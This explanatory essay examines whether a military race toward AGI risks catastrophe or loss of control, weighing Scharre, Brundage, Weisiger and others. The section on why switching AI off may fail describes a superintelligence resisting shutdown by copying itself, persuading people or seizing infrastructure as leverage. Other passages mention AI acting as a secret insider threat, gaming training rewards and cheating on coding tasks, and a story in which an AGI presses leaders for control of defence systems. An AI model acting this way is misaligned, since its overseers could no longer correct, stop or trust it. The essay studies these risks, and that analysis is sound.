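# Whether rapid progress toward artificial general intelligence would make a military AI race a catastrophic or loss-of-control risk

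## What the question asks: AGI, military command and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build it. The armed forces of the United States, China and other countries are using existing AI in weapons, intelligence and command. Analysts disagree about what would happen if armed forces adopted AGI, and in particular about whether states racing to outdo one another could hand military decisions to systems that nobody can understand, correct or stop in time.

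### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which AGI is an AI agent that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every field, and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. The looser definition, which covers only "most mental tasks", is enough for military purposes, since the work of a headquarters is largely reading, planning and writing. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly all mental tasks.

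The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because it affects how well people can oversee a system. An AGI could do the work of an intelligence analyst or a staff officer, and a military might come to rely on it heavily, but a good officer with enough time could still check much of what it produced. Nobody could check a superintelligence that way, and most scenarios in which AI overpowers its makers involve a system close to superintelligence. Researchers disagree about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, they could cause an intelligence explosion, a rise in capability so rapid that superintelligence arrives soon after AGI. Armed forces that needed years to learn how to use AGI would then be unprepared for superintelligence.

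### Where AI enters a military

"Military AI" ranges from systems that control a ship's gun to systems that warn of nuclear attack. At the lowest level, AI or simpler automation controls a single weapon. US Navy warships, for example, have air and missile defences with an automatic mode. When the crew turns it on, it detects incoming missiles and shoots them down. Countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s, as Paul Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

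The next level is intelligence analysis. Image classifiers, programs that label what appears in a picture, sort through more drone video than analysts could ever watch; the Pentagon started Project Maven for this purpose in 2017. Targeting comes after that. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the same project, brings sensor feeds together and helps officers pick out targets and pass them to the units that will strike. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $2.3 billion for it and a companion project, the Joint Fires Network. (The Department of War is the US Department of Defense under its new name.)

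Operational planning happens at a still higher level of command. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, says that several US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport, use AI planning software from the company Onebrief. Lackey works for Onebrief, so this claim comes from the seller. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, classes tools that analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders as decision-support systems, and reports that several countries already use them on the battlefield.

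Political leaders, who rank above the commanders, want to know in a crisis whether the other side is about to attack and how it would respond to their own moves. There is no clear public case of a modern AI system helping leaders answer these questions. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with VRYAN, a system meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. According to Scharre, KGB officers had an incentive to file reports and filled the system with worthless data.

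The last area is nuclear command, which comprises the sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and order a response. States have automated parts of it for decades, above all early warning. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as five missiles launched from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars had also detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction.

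Missile defence at sea also illustrates two terms used throughout the debate. With a human *in* the loop, the system tracks an incoming missile and proposes a shot, but fires only if a sailor approves. With a human *on* the loop, the crew switches the system to automatic, and it fires at anything that matches its settings while a sailor watches and can stop it. Navies accept automatic fire because several missiles may arrive at once from different directions, leaving too little time to approve each shot. When the sailor has only a few seconds to intervene, human control in practice lies in the decision to turn the system on.

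The term "in the loop" is less precise when applied to a planning staff. An officer who signs a plan is in the loop even if software chose the options, wrote the summary and left out inconvenient details. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can then make the signature a formality.

### Accident, escalation, loss of control

Warnings about military AI often conflate three outcomes that have different causes. The simplest is an accident, in which a system produces a wrong output and people or other machines act on it. In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system fired on friendly aircraft at least twice. People died, but the military could investigate, change its procedures and carry on.

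Automated forces can escalate a conflict even when each side's system does exactly what its designers intended, because the systems react to each other. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where trading algorithms have set off "flash crashes", sudden falls in price that no trader chose. A "flash war" would be fighting that escalates faster than people can intervene. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but two states at war have no regulator above them to halt the fighting.

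Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom say what control is before they discuss losing it. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they give it four requirements:

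- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

A chain of command needs all four. If a headquarters sees the battlefield only through software whose output it cannot verify, its sensing has failed, even if the software follows every order and generals still issue them all. Chin and colleagues therefore conclude that people can lose some control to AI that is far below superintelligence. Their definition is broad enough that quite ordinary breakdowns count as small losses. The military debate concerns severe and lasting losses, in which a government orders its systems to stand down and they do not, or in which it no longer dares to switch them off because it cannot fight without them. Such losses can result from dependence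 on AI or from misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

One outcome can lead to another, since a false alarm may start an exchange that automated forces then speed up. The outcomes still need different remedies, because better testing makes accidents rarer but does much less to prevent escalation between two well-tested systems interacting for the first time.

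Few of these events would be catastrophic as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word. They define a catastrophic risk as the possibility that one event, or several connected ones, will kill at least 100 million people or do harm of comparable moral significance. Most estimates of deaths in the Second World War fall below that threshold. A conventional war between the United States and China that began with a clash of drones would probably stay below it too. To reach it, the war would have to turn nuclear or involve something equally destructive. Including comparable harm matters for loss of control, because a permanent end to human say over the future might kill few people at first. Since the definition concerns a possibility, someone can think such an event unlikely and still regard the risk as catastrophic.

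### Two races

States and companies compete to build the most capable AI first (the development race), and militaries compete to put available AI to use first and most widely (the adoption race). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that an actor races to AGI if it makes decisions about AI development mainly to get there before others. They add that a race needs a finishing line. For AGI, the supposed finishing line is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The adoption race has no finishing line, because a military can always field more AI or use what it has better.

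The United States leads in developing AI but lags in putting it to military use. Scharre estimated that its companies were perhaps six to twelve months ahead of China's, but that the AI its military actually used was "charitably" five years behind the best available, and possibly ten. These are rough spoken estimates, but if the adoption lag is anywhere near that long, a one-year lead in development gives little military advantage. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy aims to shorten the lag. A state could also trail in development but be ahead in military use, because AI methods spread quickly and it can use models trained elsewhere.

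The worst case requires both a race to develop AGI and a race to adopt AI in military command. The development race could produce AGI sooner and with less care, whatever armies do with it. The adoption race could put today's unreliable systems into command posts even if AGI never arrives.

### The dispute over "arms race"

Public debate tends to describe progress toward AGI and military competition in AI as a single "AI arms race". *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the idea as conventional wisdom and points to the Trump administration's National Security Strategy, which declares that AI will decide the future of military power. Scharre rejected the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European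 Policy Analysis (CEPA), makes the related point that the leading AI companies are seeking profit, not building weapons.

Scharre's main objection concerns spending. The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, driven by their rivalry. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre compared this with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020 included $5 billion for AI research and development, roughly 0.7% of the total. Scharre later gave 80,000 Hours a figure of "about 1%", also from Bloomberg, which is probably the same estimate rounded up.

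That number is more than six years old, and the newer ones measure slightly different things. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, 1.3% of a $1.01 trillion total, as CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported, but $9.4 billion of it was for aerial drones. For 2027, the Department of War requested $58.5 billion for AI and its joint command-and-control network, about 4% of a $1.45 trillion total. Of this, $46 billion is for an "AI Arsenal", mostly large-scale computing infrastructure, and depends on a separate spending bill. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of the size requested was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's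 *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time money the administration requested into the regular budget, so parts of the wider package may survive. Without the AI Arsenal, the request for AI and joint command is $12.5 billion, again about 1% of the regular budget.

AI's small share of military spending does not quite settle whether there is an arms race, because Wallace's test is about growth in total military spending, and the American figures have changed since 2021. The Department of War's figures rise from $862 billion in 2025 to $1,009 billion in 2026, about 17% before adjusting for inflation, and the request for 2027 would add another 44%. An arms race would also require a rival's spending to grow at a similar pace, and rivalry to be the cause. Even then it would hardly be an *AI* arms race, since ships, aircraft, missile defence and munitions take far more of the money.

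In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race, but he still worries about its risks. He prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in a 1978 article as a situation in which many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Software costs little to copy, so two militaries could push each other into faster and less tested automation while spending only 1% of their budgets on it.

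There are three main views of where a military AI race leads. The first is that fast progress toward AGI would make military competition catastrophic, because the systems would outpace the people and institutions meant to supervise them. The second is that the danger is slower, smaller or of another kind, because militaries adopt new technology haltingly and have strong reasons to keep their weapons under command. The third is that falling behind a rival is worse than either. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, took this position when he said that moving too slowly carries greater risks than "imperfect alignment", according to the legal and security publication Lawfare.

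## The case that fast progress toward AGI makes a military race catastrophic

The view that a military AI race would end in catastrophe rests on a chain of five claims, each of which builds on the ones before it:

1. Within a few years, AI can plan operations and judge situations better than human military staffs can.
2. Competition rewards whichever military delegates more of its chain of command to AI.
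3. Militaries delegate faster than they learn to check the systems.
4. Some of the systems pursue things their makers did not intend.
5. By the time this becomes apparent, the military can no longer take the authority back.

The writers cited for these claims do not all accept every one of them. Scharre agrees that competition will push militaries to take people out of some decisions, but expects this to take decades. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects the pressure to build within a few years. If the first three claims are true, they are enough for a race to cause accidents or an unintended war. The last two add the risk of AI that people cannot stop.

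### How soon AI could outperform a staff

In *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, and do it better and more cheaply. The forecast excludes robots, but that matters less for a headquarters than for an infantry company, because staff officers already do most of their work on computers.

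Other forecasts are slower. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that the estimated time until AGI arrives has shortened quickly in recent years. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries might make more use of AI to propose courses of action in 15 to 20 years, and that fighting too fast for people to manage might be 30 or 40 years away.

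The earlier of Scharre's dates may be too late an estimate. In a January 2026 strategy memo for the Department of War, Pete Hegseth ordered work on AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). He wanted a first demonstration within six months, though a demonstration would still fall far short of the routine use Scharre described.

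### Gradual delegation

A military could put AI in charge without anyone deciding to. Suppose a headquarters starts using AI to draft its plans. At first the planning staff also writes its own version, and the commander compares the two. The AI finishes in minutes, and its plans are usually better. Writing the second plan takes twenty officers a day, so the staff stops doing it and only checks the AI's plans for errors. Officers who join later have never written such a plan. They can spot a bridge that will not carry a tank, but they cannot tell whether an attack on the left flank is a good idea. Commanders also have a reason to follow the AI, because losing soldiers is harder to excuse after overruling it.

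After that, the only remaining test of a plan is whether it works. Wars are a poor test because large operations are rare and each one differs from the last. Scharre described a similar difficulty with AI that estimates whether an enemy is about to attack. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no collection of real surprise attacks on which to test a warning system. If the system reports a 70% chance of attack, any explanation it gives may not reflect how it produced that number.

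*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an early survey, already described AI as increasingly taking on command and control functions. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which presents scenarios in which AI contributes to the death of nearly everyone, describes how this could happen with drone fleets. Human operators command the fleets remotely at first. As AI gets better at handling large groups of drones at once, militaries leave almost all control to it.

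Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, imagines a more sudden handover. An American AGI spends its first years producing cancer treatments and great wealth. It then urges the country's leaders to give it access to every defence system, arguing that only it can stop a Chinese AGI. They do, and within 12 hours the Chinese AGI judges an attack almost certain and strikes first. The story is not evidence of how likely such an event is, but it illustrates two weak points. A good record in medicine can lead people to trust an AGI in war, where that record proves little, and giving an AGI control of defence systems can itself alarm a rival.

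Officers may learn to distrust their tools. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with civilians of similar age and education, and found some evidence that the cadets had a more accurate sense of AI's benefits and risks. That is encouraging about automation bias, but gradual delegation doesn't require bias, because even an officer with perfect judgment would defer to a system with a better record than the staff's. This becomes dangerous when a situation differs from those in which the record was built and few people remain who could notice.

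### Speed and the flash war

Competition can push militaries to put AI in command even if its judgment is worse than a person's. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense who helped bring AI into the American military, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions faster. Scharre, who recounted the question, calls the result an arms race in speed. If a quick, mediocre decision beats a slow, good one, a military that keeps a person in every decision will lose engagements to one that does not, so both sides have to automate even if they are uncomfortable doing so. On this account, militaries could start handing command to AI before it is any better than a human staff, as long as it is faster.

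Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) warned that people who ceded effective control at that point might face catastrophic effects.

The usual precedent for a flash war is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Brundage points out that even human operators might contribute to a flash war, since those who rely too heavily on AI recommendations can pass along a system's bad reaction.

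Such a war could start from rules that each look sensible on their own. Suppose one navy programs its patrol drones to jam any aircraft that tracks them by radar, and the other programs its drones to treat jamming as the start of an attack. When the two patrols meet, they may start shooting within seconds, and both sides' ships may respond. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* adds a political cause in its scenarios, where leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten the "red lines" programmed into their drones.

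A human officer might avoid such an escalation. Scharre notes that governments can give people vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. He thinks more automation would probably make something like the Cuban Missile Crisis more brittle. Leaders in past crises also had at least some time to communicate and judge each other's intentions. Brundage doubts that hotlines would be quick enough for a flash war, and in 2025 he saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare for one.

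The comparison with finance understates the danger in one way and overstates it in another. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. However, AI does little to make missiles fly faster. Scharre estimates that a missile exchange might take several hours and a ground invasion at least days, whereas a cyberattack can disable systems in seconds. A flash war therefore seems most likely in cyberspace, or between forces already within range of each other. Leaders might still have hours to keep it from turning nuclear, and therefore catastrophic, unless they had automated the nuclear decision too. Rendall and colleagues do not rule out such automation, despite assurances from several governments. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that weaker states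 that are losing ground might find automation attractive.

### Haste in building frontier AI

The race to develop AGI could also make the AI less safe. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A state determined to be first leaves less time to work out how to make AI do what people intend, and moves money and researchers away from that work. It also has a reason to keep its progress secret, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research that both need.

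In a fast race to AGI, the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse." When many parties can each take a risky step alone, one party's bad judgment is enough for it to happen. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

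Brundage gives evidence that companies were already cutting corners in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if others did. Around 2023, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Two years later, outside testing typically lasted a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain some of the change, but Brundage reasons that companies should then also have fixed more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and users reported that Anthropic's coding tool cheated on programming problems.

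These are faults in commercial products, where mistakes usually do little harm. They matter more if armed forces adopt each new model as it appears. In his memo, Hegseth told officials to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying AI. He counted testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove when they slow things down, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. If the department met the 30-day target, a fault that a company missed in a rushed release could reach a military headquarters within a month.

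Racing also protects less against a reckless rival than its advocates hope, because the rival can steal the resulting technology. Brundage cites researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

### The triple risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) combines these worries with two older ones about arms races. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that races to AGI runs three risks at once: a rival may overtake it, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

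Rendall and colleagues discuss the risk of being overtaken only briefly. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. War is a second risk, partly because intelligence agencies can count missiles and aircraft but have no comparable way to measure AI capability. Two governments may therefore each expect to win, and one may enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have already compromised its forces. A government might also attack early for fear of a rival's coming breakthrough, although Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt this. The third risk, which sets the AI race apart from earlier ones, is that a state that controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others. If the state could not control it, the superintelligence might become dominant itself.

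A government cannot reduce all three risks by racing harder. Moving faster may lower the chance that a rival overtakes it, but it also leaves less time for safety work and gives the rival more cause for alarm. The more a government fears defeat, the more of the other two risks it is likely to accept.

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang warned that officials might come to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. They likened this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. The figure is a guess about what officials would tolerate, and the quoted passage gives no estimate of the risk itself. Hegseth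 similarly ranked slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", but the memo gives no number and does not mention loss of control.

### Why switching it off may fail

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. Whatever its goals, it could achieve almost none of them once it was off, so it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown. It might copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. This argument assumes an AI with abilities far beyond those of a good staff officer.

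Even AI far less advanced than AGI can be hard to switch off once a military depends on it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is a mild example. The company would not allow the military to use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, Fortune (2026) reported, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

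Hours later, US Central Command used Claude during strikes on Iran, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Its tasks included intelligence assessments and target identification. Until shortly before, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Sources told Defense One that replacing it could take three months or longer, CBS News reported. Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude in the war a week after the order.

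The government did not lose control in this episode, since Claude had not malfunctioned and the order itself allowed for the delay. But if Trump had given the order because the model was corrupting target lists, the Pentagon would have had to choose between fighting with a system it suspected and fighting without one while it spent months on a replacement.

To reduce this kind of dependence, Hegseth's memo requires designs that let the department replace components quickly. That would help officials swap one company's model for another's, but it would not help much if both models had the same fault or if the staff had forgotten how to work without AI.

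War also makes a fault harder to confirm. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write that conflict can make it harder for people to observe a failure, work out its cause and then intervene. In combat, enemy deception or jamming could explain almost any strange result. A commander who suspects the AI has to weigh that suspicion against the certainty of being slower than the enemy without it. Kempkey and colleagues note that commanders may value predictable systems enough to resist this pressure. Their study is of smaller wars, and they call loss of control the most speculative of the dangers they examine.

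### Putting odds on the chain

The chance that all five claims hold is the product of their individual chances, provided that each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. If each claim has a 50% chance, the result is about 3%. At 80% each it is about 33%, and at 90% about 59%. People could reasonably disagree about whether a claim like "militaries delegate faster than they learn to check" deserves 50% or 80%, and the same disagreement across all five claims changes the result about tenfold.

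Judging each claim in isolation and then multiplying the probabilities gives too low a figure, because the claims share causes. A fierce race would make rapid delegation, poor checking and badly tested AI more likely all at once. Suppose a fierce race and a calm period are equally likely, and each of the five steps has an 80% probability in the race and 20% in the calm period. Each step then has a 50% probability overall, and multiplying these gives about 3% for the whole chain. The correct figure is about 16%, the average of 33% in the race and almost zero in the calm period. If the first steps occur, the world is probably in the fierce race, so the remaining steps become more likely.

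Catastrophe could also come by other routes, such as a flash war, which does not require any AI with unintended aims. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats attacks on infrastructure by military AI as a separate catastrophic danger. If the five-step chain had a 3% probability and an unrelated route had 5%, the chance of at least one would be about 8%. Shared causes would lower that combined chance. Two routes that both depend on a fierce race will tend to occur in the same futures, so adding their probabilities counts some of those futures twice.

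Kempkey and colleagues study how small wars might lead to a war between great powers by multiplying four rates: how often small wars occur, how often great powers join them, how often the fighting then escalates, and how often attempts to calm it fail. They warn that treating such pathways separately can understate the total risk, because the pathways reinforce one another, or overstate it, because a common cause gets counted more than once. They don't offer a formula for loss of control, because its numbers would look more precise than the evidence allows.

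The five claims establish only that a military cannot take its authority back. To reach catastrophe, the argument also needs a sixth claim, that the systems then cause harm comparable to 100 million deaths. If that claim also has an 80% probability, the combined probability falls from 33% to 26%. Such harm may be likely to follow if the AI controls weapons, but it is much less likely if the AI only writes intelligence summaries.

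*Military AI Cyber Agents* also criticizes writers for mostly describing loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms". That criticism applies best to the last step of the argument, because no military has yet tried and failed to take authority back from an AI system. For the claim about competition, there is at least Hegseth's memo, which tells officials to measure how fast they deploy AI. The evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue unintended aims includes cases, cited by Rendall and colleagues, of systems that knowingly broke rules to earn a reward in training.

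### Where the objections apply

The main objections attack different parts of the chain, so an answer to one may leave the others standing.

| Claim | What critics say against it |
|---|---|
| AI soon outperforms human staffs | Progress may stall, or skill at tests may not carry over to war |
| Competition rewards delegation | Commanders prefer systems they can predict, and good use of AI matters more than having it first |
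| Delegation outruns checking | Procurement is slow, and training, testing and law keep people in charge |
| Some systems pursue unintended things | Developers can make AI do what they intend, or detect it when they fail |
| The military cannot take authority back | Forces can replace systems or keep ways of fighting without them |
| The result is catastrophic | Nuclear deterrence still limits what any attacker can gain |

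In response to the point about slow procurement, Brundage accepts that bureaucracy and a strong preference for human control may delay the use of AI. He argues that states will come to see delay as intolerable once others stop waiting. This forecast depends heavily on how much advantage the faster adopters gain.

Two other contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* disagree with Brundage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm or invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, winning the race is worth less than the racers believe, so they have less reason to take risks to win it. Sarah Kreps, who studies international politics and technology, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. On that view, faster and more open development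 could make the world safer.

People who think falling behind is the greater danger can agree with all five claims. They could accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and still choose to race if they thought they would otherwise probably lose and that losing would be nearly as bad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected officials to reason this way.

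## The case that the danger is slower, smaller or of a different kind

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it was "kind of bonkers" to doubt that AGI could transform society within a few decades. But he expects machine-speed war to be decades away, and he is unconvinced by stories in which an AI simply takes over the world. Other critics of the catastrophic case also accept that AI is powerful and that militaries will use it. They doubt that intelligence wins wars by itself, that armed forces will hand over command quickly, or that superintelligence deserves more worry than the mistakes of existing systems.

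### The limits of intelligence in war

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, leaves open whether anyone will soon build AGI and asks what a military could do with it. Weisiger expects AGI to give militaries real advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate.

One limit on the advantage of better planning comes from game theory. Suppose an attacker can come through either of two mountain passes, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin (a mixed strategy), the attacker finds an open pass half the time, and better planning can't raise those odds. Weisiger argues that war pushes both sides toward this unpredictability, so even a perfect planner would lose often.

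Brilliant military plans are usually also gambles. The German conquest of France in 1940 depended on French and British generals misreading where the main attack would come. If they had noticed their mistake sooner and moved forces toward the Ardennes, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might have found the best available gamble, but it could not have made the plan safe.

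Defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, while attackers who mass their forces risk having them destroyed. An AGI that could simulate these tactics might find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Opponents also develop countermeasures to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and netting. Because modern firepower destroys equipment so fast, an army with AGI could fight only as hard as its factories and supply lines could replace its losses.

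Winning battles may not bring political success either. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength. Weisiger doubts that even perfectly worded propaganda could persuade people to give up their core interests, and thinks that suspicion of AI propaganda might harden their resistance.

In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, using AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. This gives some support to Weisiger's point about politics, and less to the one about planning. Bombing has often failed to make governments give in, and using AI to pick targets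 faster does not change what bombing can achieve.

Weisiger thinks AGI would most plausibly outdo people by a wide margin in cyberwar, but even there he sees no reliable way for it to get into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Air gaps are weaker than this suggests. Scharre points out that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, spread across air-gapped networks after its designers had lost the ability to direct it. But Stuxnet was a sophisticated, purpose-built weapon, and disabling a whole country would require many such attacks to succeed at once.

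Scharre also complains that writing on AGI often lacks a specific mechanism for takeover. In many accounts, he says, AGI arrives and then "magic happens": the system improves itself within hours or weeks, builds robot factories and takes over the world. When he asks how it would get past physical constraints, the answer is that a superintelligence would work that out. He thinks that for an AI or a small group to seize a political system, society would probably have to be more digitally connected than current trends suggest, and armed forces much more automated. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about states. A country that built AGI would still have to find valuable tasks the AGI could do at a reasonable cost, and turning the AGI's abilities into power might sometimes be unworkable.

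The example of the two passes also shows where a better planner would gain, because people are bad at being random. If the defender guards the northern pass 60% of the time, an attacker who notices can go south and find that pass open 60% of the time. Small advantages like this add up. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent engagements has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Poker, a game of chance and hidden information, works the same way. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, although it lost many of the individual hands.

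AGI might also ease the resupply limit. An essay in Small Wars Journal suggests that AGI could greatly expand the economy and industrial production, which would let an army replace more of the equipment it loses. But new factories take time to build, so this would matter more in a long rivalry than in a short war.

People who fear loss of control could accept almost everything Weisiger says, because he is writing about what an AGI could do to an enemy. They worry that the headquarters using the AGI will gradually hand decisions over to it, which requires only that it plan better than the human staff. If it wins 55 engagements out of 100 where the staff would have won 50, the 45 defeats will look like the normal losses of any war.

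Prepared defences and air gaps also protect a military much better from its enemies than from its own AI, which already has access to its networks and plans. Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) makes this point and calls AI that secretly works against its users "a new kind of insider threat." Weisiger adds that a military AGI, especially a new one, could have blind spots that a determined enemy might find and exploit. That makes quick conquest less likely but early delegation to the AGI more dangerous.

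Weisiger concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about what it will soon be able to do. If they understood its limits, they would have little reason to race in secret or to attack a rival that was about to build AGI. This is reassuring only to the extent that leaders are sceptical of such claims, and the Trump administration's National Security Strategy does not reflect that scepticism.

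### Slow militaries and cautious commanders

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Scharre named adoption as the biggest barrier to machine-speed war. Officers first have to imagine a force built around swarms of drones. Procurement rules and established suppliers then make it hard for newcomers to sell them one. Militaries then have to figure out how to use it. Scharre compares this to a chief executive who buys every employee a chatbot subscription. The business changes only once people have experimented and reorganised their work. This is harder for militaries because they never really know what works until they fight.

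Professional identity also slows the adoption of automation. The US Air Force and the US Army fly very similar drones made by the same company. In the Air Force, where being a pilot carries prestige, the people who fly them wear flight suits and sit in a mock cockpit on the ground. The Army calls its people operators, adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier, and has been more open to letting one person control several aircraft. But the Army had its own tradition that soldiers should be where the fighting is, so during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan it sent its drone operators overseas even though they could have worked from the United States.

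Commanders also have good reason to distrust tools that fail. After the Patriot system shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the American military effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. The military had withdrawn authority from an automated system within weeks. American forces could do without it because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground. A navy under missile attack from China might not be able to switch off its defences after a similar mistake.

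Current and former Chinese officers tell Scharre that they doubt AI's reliability and want people to supervise it, sometimes using a phrase that translates as "above the loop". China's system also favours control from the top. Both points count against the argument, sometimes made by Washington officials, that China will automate faster because its leaders do not trust their own people. But Scharre worries that, in such a system, the military may field a drone with a high failure rate if Xi Jinping orders it to, especially if officers feel they are behind the United States.

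Scharre also thinks some of the feared escalation is less likely than it sounds. He knows of no clear historical example of an accidental war. A collision between Chinese and American drones could cause a political crisis, but he doubts it would lead to full-scale war unless leaders wanted an excuse to fight. AI may prevent some wars by making surprise attacks harder to prepare. He also suggests that nuclear warning officers could ask an AI to argue that an alarm is false, which would prompt them to check for a training tape or a faulty sensor.

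Scharre most fears dangers outside ordinary military command, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon and malware that adapts to defenders the way a virus evolves. He expects automation to take over much sooner in cyberspace than elsewhere.

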